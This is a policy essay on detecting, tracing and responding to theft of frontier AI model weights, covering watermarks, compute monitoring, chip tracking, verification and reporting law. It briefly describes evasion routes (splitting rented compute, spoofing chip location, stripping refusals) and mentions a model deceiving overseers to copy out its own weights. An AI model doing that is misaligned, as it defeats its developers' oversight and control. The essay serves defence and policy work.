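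Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* claims that Meta had put a unique identifier in the files to trace leaks, and that the leaker left it in. It also says Meta seemed to have taken no action in the first few days. Meta doesn't appear to have confirmed the identifier, so this is weak evidence that the company marked its copies.

The evidence is better for Miqu, the Mistral model that appeared online in late January 2024. Users suspected where it came from because it expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed the leak and described the files as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. (Quantised means stored with less precise numbers, which makes the files smaller.)

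Mistral says it used a watermark, but it has apparently never explained how the mark worked or whether it led to the leaker. Mensch knew that the leaker worked for a customer, which would fit a watermark with a different code in each customer's copy, but he could have learned this in other ways. On the page where the leaker had posted the files, he left only a suggestion, *Might consider attribution*, and didn't demand their removal. The discussion below it contains only users' guesses about the watermark.

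Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed this from the leaked weights. Their test again gave a p-value too small to store, while two unrelated models of the same size gave p-values above 0.5. This is a useful check on the test because the answer was already public.

The Miqu result also shows a limit of descent tests. It connects Miqu to Meta's model, which anyone could license, but doesn't show that the files came from Mistral. The same problem would arise with the weights from the Fireworks breaches if they were customised open models. Any two models adapted from the same open original would look related, so a customer would need its own code or secret questions to show that a suspect model came from its version.

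### How much proof an accusation needs

The table compares the methods by their risk of a false match. The figures for codes and secret questions come from the illustrative calculations above, not measured rates.

| What the investigator has | Method | Risk of matching an unrelated model | What the developer needs from before the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Descent test | Investigator sets it, far below one in a billion if she likes | The original weights, or some layers |
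| Weights | A code in each copy | Below 1 in 10^21 | Codes in all copies, and a register |
| Answers | Secret questions | Below one in a million with 30 matches out of 1,024 | Questions trained into the model and kept secret |
| Answers | Order of training data | Investigator sets it; one in 100 million is realistic | The training texts in their exact order |
| Answers | General similarity | 0% to 67% in *CertClaim*'s comparison | Access to the original model |
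| Text only | Comparison with siblings | Only approximate | A late checkpoint and the training data |

When stolen models are rare, most accusations can be wrong even if the test has a low false-alarm rate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance, before testing, that a service runs a stolen model. If the test catches 90% of stolen models and wrongly flags 1% of others, a positive result raises that chance to only about 8%. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million, a positive result raises it to 99.999%.

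Even when chance is this unlikely, human error or something else could still explain the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues found by accident that a popular research model had almost certainly been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation. A developer that made a similar mistake, such as mislabelling a checkpoint or mixing up two codes, could accuse the wrong party with great statistical confidence. The training-order test also can't rule out distillation by itself, because a student model that learned from the original's answers isn't strictly independent of the original's training.

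Some methods also let a dishonest accuser fabricate evidence. *SELF* (2025) reports that its researchers raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% by choosing the inputs for one well-known fingerprint, without changing either model. The paper promotes a rival method, but the weakness matters because if one government accuses another of theft based on a test that the injured company designed and ran, the accused can reasonably ask who chose the inputs.

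A developer can answer that question only if it prepares before it suspects anyone. It could deposit sealed copies of its codes and secret questions, along with checksums of its checkpoints, with an independent body. The deposit dates would prove that it hadn't invented them afterwards. The independent body could then test the suspect model alongside unrelated models, without telling the examiners which is which, and publish the false-alarm rate with the result.

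The amount of proof needed depends on how it will be used. A weak match is a good reason for a company to search its own records. A company suing for damages usually has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. No court sets the standard for publicly accusing a state, but a mistake could bring sanctions or retaliation against an innocent country. Before making an accusation, a government should probably want a match in the weights or on secret questions, a check that rules out hosted access and distillation, and separate evidence of who took the copy. The separate evidence matters because a stolen model can be passed on several times, and the company running it may have bought it without knowing it was stolen.

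### Models that nobody outside can examine

An investigator can use these methods only if she has access to the model or something it has written. If a state runs a stolen model only inside its own intelligence agency, she has no weights to compare, no service to query and no text to read. *TinyMLOps* (2022) made the same point about watermarks before large language models became popular. Watermarks can prove a theft but don't prevent it, and the owner may never find out if the thief uses the weights privately.

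Better identification might make private use more common. Banerjee expects a developer to recognise its own model easily if a state released it or sold access to it, which gives a careful state a reason to do neither. Criminals and ideological leakers would find it harder to keep a model private because they need customers or an audience. Marks and fingerprints are therefore most useful against these two groups, which are already the easiest to notice.

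A private copy may still be discovered years later, for example if another country's spies steal it in turn. The developer will then need its register of codes, its secret questions and a few layers of a model it may have retired long ago. Storing these costs almost nothing, and without them the developer might not be able to tell where the theft happened, even with a complete set of the stolen weights.

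## Watching for the computing power a stolen model needs

A thief who hides a stolen model and its answers from outsiders still needs hardware to run it. The weights fit on a few hard drives, but running a frontier model takes dozens of specialised chips, and running it at scale takes hundreds or thousands. Other people make, ship, house and power those chips, and some of them might notice an unusual customer.

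The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a legal project in which four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. They could carry the data unnoticed, but they had to rent about 300 servers from someone else.

### How many chips a copy needs

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips it uses. The minimum number of chips is therefore the total size of the weights (the number of weights times the bytes per weight) divided by the fast memory of one chip, rounded up.

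Take a model with 1.8 trillion weights, the size Brown and colleagues assumed in their example. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight it fills 3.6 TB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 45 of them. A thief can convert the weights to a smaller number format, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 8 bits each they fill 1.8 TB and need 23 chips. Newer chips lower the number further:

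| Bits per weight | Size | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 45 | 26 | 13 |
| 8 | 1.8 TB | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.9 TB | 12 | 7 | 4 |

The B300 came out about three years after the H100. A stolen copy that needed 45 chips to run when its holder hid it might need four by the time the holder uses it.

The chips also need working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token of each conversation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists what determines how much they need, including the model's design, the number format, the length of the text and how many requests run at once. If the model needs half a megabyte per token, five people with conversations of 10,000 tokens each need 25 GB. Three standard servers with eight H100s each have 1.92 TB in total, which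 leaves 120 GB free after loading the 8-bit weights, so 24 chips are enough for a handful of users.

Now suppose the thief wants 2,000 AI agents working in parallel, each keeping track of 50,000 tokens. Each agent needs 25 GB. A group of 48 H100s has 3.84 TB, and after loading the weights it has room for 81 agents. The thief needs 25 such groups, or 1,200 chips. (Some newer designs use several times less working memory, so this could be a large overestimate. The calculation also shows only what fits, not how fast it runs.)

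Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At that price, the small installation costs about $750,000 and the large one about $37.5 million. Electricity use is unlikely to reveal either. Scher and Thiergart estimate that even 5,000 H100s draw only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to expose a secret data centre. At the same rate, the small installation's 24 chips use about as much as 26 homes.

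Watching for computing power is therefore more promising against misuse that needs a lot of it. Running thousands of agents to search for software flaws or do AI research takes an installation that many people would know about, while a small group could get advice on a biological weapon from a model running on three servers.

### Checking who rents the chips

Renting is the easiest way to get chips for a few weeks, and until recently almost anyone could do it. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The servers' operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

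American export law covered the sale of such chips but not their rental. The Commerce Department did not treat cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits rental indirectly, by restricting shipments of the hardware. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are based in China, Macau or other listed countries, or owned by companies based there. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the capacity between linked sites.

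*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The 1,200-chip installation would exceed that, but a customer could run 31 of the small installations and stay below it.

The questions suppliers now have to ask may matter more than the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries or have owners there, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may have to look into their customers' customers. This could expose a front company, but the rule doesn't apply to a criminal group with no connection to a listed country.

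DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024) describes a broader check that the Commerce Department proposed that year. American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who might be training a large model for use in cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. Even if it did, someone running a stolen model might never trigger a report, because the developer has already trained the model.

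In January, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate rented computing directly. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

The November rule also abolished an export control on the weights themselves, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. This probably makes little difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement.

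Identity checks look most useful against a criminal group that tries to rent chips under a false name, but they don't stop one that breaks into an honest customer's account and runs the stolen model there.

### What the workload gives away

A cloud company can see much about how its chips are being used without reading any data. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs lists power use, how busy each chip is, and the traffic to its memory and to other chips. Researchers have used such measurements to tell different kinds of AI work apart, but Scher and Thiergart note that nobody in those studies was trying to hide anything. In their example, training keeps chips 40% busy and answering questions keeps them 20% busy, so a state could disguise training as answering questions by running it at half speed.

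Thousands of companies rent chips to run large open models. A stolen model of similar size and design would use the chips in much the same way, so whoever runs it doesn't need to disguise it. To tell the difference, the cloud provider would have to read the weights in the chips' memory and compare them with a fingerprint from the developer.

A tool that can read any model in memory would put honest customers at risk, because it could also read a hospital's patient records or a rival developer's unreleased weights. An intruder who took over the tool could use it to steal them. Confidential computing, which protects a developer's weights from the cloud company's staff, would also prevent those staff from inspecting stolen weights.

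Even collecting customers' names is contentious. CDT, a civil liberties group, objected in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* that the 2024 proposal would force providers to give the government customer details that federal law protects unless investigators have a subpoena or other legal order. None of the American rules and proposals described here would require providers to inspect the models their customers run.

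Scher and Thiergart suggest a less intrusive method for international inspections. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, record the pattern that each approved model makes on the chips, and afterwards check only that the chips keep to those patterns. They wouldn't need to see what a model is asked, because answering questions about sport makes much the same pattern as answering questions about hacking. Inspectors might detect a stolen model because its pattern would match none of the recorded ones. However, a commercial cloud has no list of approved models, since its customers may run whatever they like.

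### Following the chips themselves

A holder who wants his own hardware has to buy chips, and exporting the best ones to China already requires a licence. Smugglers still get many through, and investigations are slow. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. 80,000 Hours reports that smugglers in another case replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a bill that would double the time limit for prosecutions to ten years. Its sponsors say such operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute.

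The known networks dealt in very large quantities. An order for 24 chips would be much harder to notice. Informants might help, and in May the Senate passed a bill that would pay them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, as Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. The bill still needed House approval.

Location checks are meant to show whether a chip has left the country it was sold to. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its reply, and the chip proves its identity with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine at the approved site answer instead.

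Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, estimates location partly from such delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It was largely voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require the software at cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold, and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing.

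The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia staff privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

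The bill also allows weaker methods. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits would satisfy the March version, and that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

Tracking the location of chips could help keep them from a state that has too few, but it reveals little about how they are used. It would not catch a thief who rents a server in Norway, because the server's chips are where they should be.

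### Attacks that seem too capable

A stolen model's capabilities might also reveal the theft. If a minor gang had begun producing complete working exploits for one program after another in April 2026, when only selected defenders had Mythos Preview, analysts would have had good reason to ask which model the gang was using.

There seems to be no published method for judging this. The same attacks could come from unusually skilled people, a resold account, or a model that some government had trained in secret. They also stop being evidence of theft once an open model is equally capable, so a thief who has waited a year would probably not stand out. Still, this is one of the few signals that could expose a state, because it depends on what happens to the victims and not on access to the state's buildings. Sharing such suspicions is mostly voluntary, and a company may not want to announce that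 its model could be the one involved.

The table gives a rough judgement of each signal against the actors for whom hardware matters most.

| Signal | Legal position, early December 2026 | Criminal group renting chips | State short of chips | State with its own data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Rule in force for listed countries; general checks only proposed | Fair chance, unless it hijacks an account | Some chance if it rents on a large scale | None |
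| Workload pattern | No duty to inspect models | Poor | Poor | None |
| Chip purchases | Licences required; rewards for informants not yet law | Little, since it rents | Fair for large orders | Little |
| Chip location | Required by Nvidia of some customers; law pending | None | Some, if it relies on smuggled chips | Little |
| Unusual attacks | Mostly voluntary | Some, for a few months | Some, for a few months | Some, if it attacks openly |

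### Counting chips when nobody can count copies

Hidden copies would also be a problem for an international agreement to limit AI. Suppose two countries agree to stop using models above a certain capability, and each deletes its copies in front of the other's inspectors. Neither can prove it hasn't kept another copy on a drive in a safe. A government might even declare in good faith that no copies remain on its territory, because it doesn't know a gang there has one.

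Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the theft can't be detected the way nuclear inspectors detect missing uranium, by comparing the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves. Stolen weights are more like smallpox, since a small sample of the virus can be grown into more. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have the virus, but in 2014 staff clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s.

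Proposals for verification concentrate on chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories can make the chips needed for AI, so inspectors could track the chips from production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors can check against a declared inventory.

Most of these proposals are designed to catch training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a country could save records of a training run and let inspectors repeat parts of it on a neutral set of computers. This can confirm how someone trained a declared model, but it can't reveal an undeclared copy of another model. Scher and Thiergart also consider limiting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't train a large model together. By design, the limits leave enough capacity for answering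 questions in text, which is all that the holder of a stolen model needs.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored building. That limit is based on computing power, but a stolen model first needs enough memory to hold its weights. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, enough for the assumed model at 4 bits per weight. Sixteen H200s have about the same computing power but 2.26 TB of memory, enough for the model at 8 bits. A country could therefore obey the limit and still run a hidden copy for a few dozen users at each of many unmonitored sites. Scher and colleagues accept that if a dangerous model already exists, an agreement must also control how models are run, and that this would take more invasive measures.

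*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use attached devices that record network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The plan covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which is far above the scale of a copy running on 24 chips. This limit is partly meant to keep governments from inspecting everyone's computing.

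Whistleblowers, interviews and spies could in principle reveal a copy that nobody is running, because some people know where it is. These methods also need no new technology. But if only three people know about the copy, investigators may not find any of them to interview, and all three may be unwilling to talk.

Counting chips can limit how useful a hidden copy is while the agreement lasts, but it gives much less warning if a country decides to leave. Training a new frontier model would take months, during which other countries could respond. Loading a 3.6 TB copy from storage at one gigabyte per second takes an hour, so a country with a hidden copy and suitable chips could be using the model on the day it expelled the inspectors.

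Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a few heavily guarded places from the start of training, with security that the other side can verify. They warn that this "may be the only chance to monitor inference", meaning the running of finished models. Such security could take years to build, so they want the work to begin long before any agreement.

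## What to do when a theft is suspected

A company that suspects a theft of weights usually has to respond without proof, because a thief who only stores the copy leaves no further evidence. In a hypothetical case, a security team discovers a backdoor on 1 March on a server that manages backups. Traces on the machine show that the intruder arrived nine months earlier. The network logs show no large transfer, but they go back only six months. The intruder could have read two checkpoints of an unreleased model from that server, one early and one nearly finished, both saved before the logs begin. Nobody has seen either checkpoint in use.

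### Saving the evidence before cleaning up

Preserving the logs is most urgent. The system deletes the oldest day every night, so a week's delay would widen the gap in the logs from about 90 days to 97. Within the hour, someone should switch off automatic deletion and block outgoing data from the weight storage. The team can then copy the disks and memory of the affected machines, recording a checksum for each copy and who handled it, so that a court could rely on the copies later.

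It is hard to decide how long to leave the machines untouched. If the team rebuilds them on the first day, it may destroy the only evidence of what data was taken in June. If it waits a month, researchers lose a month's work on those systems, and an intruder who notices the investigation can erase his traces. Once outgoing data is blocked, spending a few days carefully copying the machines does less harm than either. The EU's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that is worth borrowing. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bars a provider investigating a serious incident from altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has told the authorities.

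The company should also save its inventory of copies and its register of forensic watermarks as they stood on 1 March. Staff will move and replace many copies during the clean-up. If they overwrite the register, a stolen copy that turns up in 2029 may carry a watermark that nobody can look up.

### Acting on a one-in-five chance

Next, the company has to decide whether to act as if a full copy of the weights was stolen. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the intruder reached the weights and, if he did, a 40% chance that he copied a whole checkpoint during the missing months. The chance of a theft is then 20%, and the absence of visible misuse barely lowers it.

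Whether 20% is enough depends on what each mistake costs. Assume, purely for illustration:

- Responding as if the theft happened costs $30 million. This pays for new keys, rebuilt servers, tests of the model, private warnings and a watch lasting years.
- If a thief has the model and nobody responds, the expected harm to everyone is $1 billion. A prompt response lowers this to $700 million.
- If the company waits, it has a 10% chance of getting proof before the harm occurs. It then responds with the same effect.

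With t as the chance of a theft, and costs in millions of dollars:

cost of assuming theft = 30 + 700t

cost of waiting for proof = t × [0.1 × (30 + 700) + 0.9 × 1,000] = 973t

| Chance of a theft | Assume theft | Wait for proof |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $65 million | $49 million |
| 11% | $107 million | $107 million |
| 20% | $170 million | $195 million |
| 50% | $380 million | $487 million |

The company should therefore respond once it thinks a theft is more than about 11% likely, well short of proof. Waiting makes more sense when proof is likely to emerge in time. If the intruder belonged to an extortion gang, the chance of timely proof might be 60%, which would raise the threshold to about 22%.

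The calculation counts harm to everyone, but the company pays for the response and other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of that harm. Acting as if the weights were stolen would then cost it 30 + 70t, and waiting would cost it 100t, so waiting is cheaper for the company whenever t, the probability of theft, is below 100%. The numbers are made up, but companies do have this incentive to wait, and it is the best argument for requiring them to report a suspected theft instead of letting them decide.

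### Which checkpoint, and how dangerous

A company can't compare a missing copy with its own files, so it has to use what the thief could reach to infer what he probably took. In the example, the storage system records only when someone last read each file. The early checkpoint was last read in July, during the gap, which is consistent with either a theft or an ordinary backup. A researcher opened the nearly finished checkpoint last week, which overwrote any earlier date.

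The records weakly suggest that the thief took the early checkpoint, but they don't rule out the more capable model. If the company plans for the more capable model and is wrong, it will have spent extra on testing and alarmed people about abilities the thief lacks. Wrongly planning for the early checkpoint would leave everyone unprepared for what the thief can do. The company should test both, partly because the early checkpoint may have no trained-in refusals for the thief to remove.

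Testers should also remove the refusals from the other model. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A thief who could steal frontier weights could surely afford that. Tests of the finished product would understate the danger, while tests that assume unlimited skill, hardware and data would overstate it for most thieves, so the company could run one set of tests that assumes a small group's resources and another that assumes a state's. The stripped version is also worth stealing, so testers should keep it on a disconnected network and delete it afterwards.

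Because the company has the same model as any thief, it can use the model to find flaws in widely used software and report them to the software's makers, who can patch them before they are exploited. This helps even if the theft never happened, because the flaws existed anyway.

### Whom to warn, and when

Keeping quiet about a suspected theft is useful at first, because an intruder who thinks nobody has noticed him may connect again, and investigators can then learn which servers he uses and perhaps who else he has attacked. Most of this benefit ends when the company blocks his access, because he will then know he has been noticed. After that, the company's evidence, watermark codes and secret questions are still worth hiding, but it can announce a theft without revealing them.

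The breach of the password manager LastPass shows how stolen data can stay dangerous. In August 2022 the company reported a break-in and said it had seen no evidence of access to customers' data. That December it disclosed that an attacker had copied backups of customers' encrypted password vaults. Customers could then change their passwords so that the stolen vaults held only old ones. Investigators have since linked cryptocurrency thefts, some more than a year after the breach, to secrets kept in those vaults. A software maker or hospital warned about a stolen AI model has no password to change, but it can fix its systems before the thief attacks them.

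Announcing the theft to everyone at once could prompt a thief who was saving the copy for a crisis to use it earlier. If the announcement leads to widespread patching, the copy will lose its value sooner, and the thief will have less reason to wait. In the earlier worked example, cutting the copy's average useful life from ten months to two was enough to make the thief act immediately.

A sensible order is to tell the government and a few makers of critical software in confidence, give them time to act, and then inform the public. Researchers who find software flaws commonly allow 90 days before publishing, which seems a reasonable starting point, though the secret may not last that long. If the company tells 20 organisations and each independently has a 3% chance of leaking, there is a 46% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.97^20).

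Public disclosure also needs stronger evidence than a private warning, because a false alarm does more harm. Suppose that, compared with a private warning, an announcement does an extra $60 million of harm through lost business, public alarm and the risk of provoking the thief, but prevents an extra $150 million of harm if the weights were stolen. The announcement is then worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 40%. The company in the example, which puts the chance at 20%, should warn defenders privately, keep investigating and prepare an announcement in case its estimate rises.

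### What the law requires

In the United States, the company would probably not have to tell AI regulators about the theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the duty does not cover the theft of a copy that has stayed dormant and injured nobody.

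The law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights doesn't become one until someone has died or been hurt. If a thief waits three years to misuse the weights, the duty to report begins only then, and only if somebody connects the injury to the stolen model.

One part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report a model that deceived its overseers and copied out its own weights, but not a spy who stole the same weights.

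New York's RAISE Act originally went further. Under the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. That could have covered a dormant copy of a dangerous model. But Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's wording about death or bodily injury. Developers still have 72 hours to report, starting when they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to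 report risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but neither applies while stolen weights stay hidden and unused.

European law is less clear. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that legislators seem to have chosen to cover only risks that have materialised. A theft in which the weights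 are kept hidden therefore probably doesn't have to be reported under the Act, unless losing them is itself serious harm to the developer's property.

The Code of Practice covers weight theft much more directly. Its text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion of a link is enough. The Code defines exfiltration broadly, as access to weights or their transfer from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. On a plain reading, the company in the example should report, since an intruder may well have reached its weights. However, the Act's definitions take priority where the Code uses the same terms, so a company that wanted to stay silent could argue that nothing counts as a serious incident until somebody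 suffers harm.

| Rule | Must a developer report a theft with no visible harm? | To whom | Deadline when the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
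| EU Code of Practice | Apparently yes, but open to dispute | The same | Five days |

The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the remaining risk. A company could therefore close the case while the thief still has the weights. If the case had to stay open as long as a dormant copy existed, the company could owe 13 updates a year with nothing new to report. The company must keep its records for at least five years, which may be too short for a model with a lasting biological ability. Companies can use a standard reporting form that the Commission issued in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious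 incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

American securities rules may require disclosure in more cases than the AI laws do. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have generally had four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule applies even if the incident injured no one, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. But the rule exists to inform shareholders, it doesn't cover privately held companies, and a company that thinks there is a 20% chance of theft may decide that the incident is not material.

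California and New York could close the gap by requiring developers to report confidentially to regulators when they have good reason to think that someone took a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The main objection is that developers might report every minor intrusion and overwhelm regulators with false alarms. Limiting the requirement to intrusions that reached systems holding the weights would avoid much of this. The reports would also be a target for spies, since they would reveal which companies have poor security.

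### A watch with an end date

After the clean-up, someone has to keep looking for the model. This work includes checking criminal markets for offers of the weights, testing suspicious services with the secret questions, and asking cloud companies and government agencies about attacks that seem too advanced. It needs a named owner and its own budget, because the people who ran the investigation will move on. Whoever does it should also keep a short file that a newcomer could use years later, listing the codes, the contacts and where the evidence is stored.

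The company should decide when to stop looking for signs of misuse based on how useful the stolen copy still is. A lack of such signs is no reason to stop, because the thief may wait before using the model. But if the company never stops, old cases will take people away from protecting newer and more dangerous models.

Suppose a year of watching costs $1 million and would prevent $40 million of harm if the thief has the model and it is still useful. With t = 20% and monthly persistence P, another year is worthwhile after n months if

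0.2 × P^n × 40 > 1

The left side falls below 1 after about 20 months at P = 0.9, and after about 17 years at P = 0.99, the figure used earlier for a lasting biological ability. A sensible rule is to review the case every six months and stop watching for each type of misuse once an open model can do the same thing or defences have made the ability much less dangerous. The company should keep the codes and evidence after it stops watching, because a court may still want them.

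### What governments have prepared

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three AI emergencies, including the theft of model weights. In the theft scenario, a developer has paused work on a powerful new model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build even more powerful systems. The state then either loses control of those systems or uses them against other countries.

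Wasil and colleagues list steps for the government's first 48 hours when a model is escaping its developer's control, but they have no equivalent list for stolen weights. They argue that the government has few options after such a theft because nobody can "unrelease" the weights, and the government might need an agreement with everyone who holds them. They therefore focus mostly on prevention. The government could watch for signs that a foreign state is planning a theft, lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker or disrupt its hacking operations before the theft. For the most dangerous models, it could move the research into a national laboratory.

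This is right that a government can't get the copy back, but too pessimistic about what else it can do. It can warn software makers, help the developer search for other footholds in its systems, and watch the suspected thief's hardware. These steps matter most while the copy is dormant, a period the scenario hardly allows for because its thief uses the model straight away. Several of the study's general recommendations would also help with a dormant copy, including a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, auditors inside the companies, written plans with triggers for action, and regular drills. A drill based on the March example would quickly show whether anyone in government knew whom to call about a 20% chance of theft.

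The government has since lost one source of information that the study relied on. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they were being protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, proposed a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about AI security threats, and recommended adding AI to the government's guides for responding to cyber incidents. Those proposals are a reasonable basis for handling stolen weights, but the United States appears to have no public plan for doing so.

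The House Homeland Security Committee's November report, written with the select committee on China, also recommends sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The investigation covered American companies' use of Chinese models, and none of its five findings concerns stolen weights. A channel for sharing information designed around those findings would carry warnings about fraudulent accounts and suspicious questions. To help with a dormant stolen copy, it would also need to carry a developer's unconfirmed suspicion of theft, a description of what the missing model can do and, for a few trusted recipients, a way to recognise it.

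### Punishing a theft whose product never appears

Prosecutors can bring charges even if no one has used the stolen weights. Under US federal law, it is a crime to steal a trade secret or to knowingly possess a stolen one. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about the chips and software in the company's AI computing systems to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors charged him with trade secret theft in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The case didn't involve model weights, but it shows that prosecutors can convict an insider who leaves records of the copying and stays where police can make an arrest.

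Federal prosecutors usually have five years after a crime to bring charges, so a thief who hides the weights for six may escape prosecution for taking them. Prosecutors could still try to charge him with possessing the weights if they could show that he had them and knew they were stolen.

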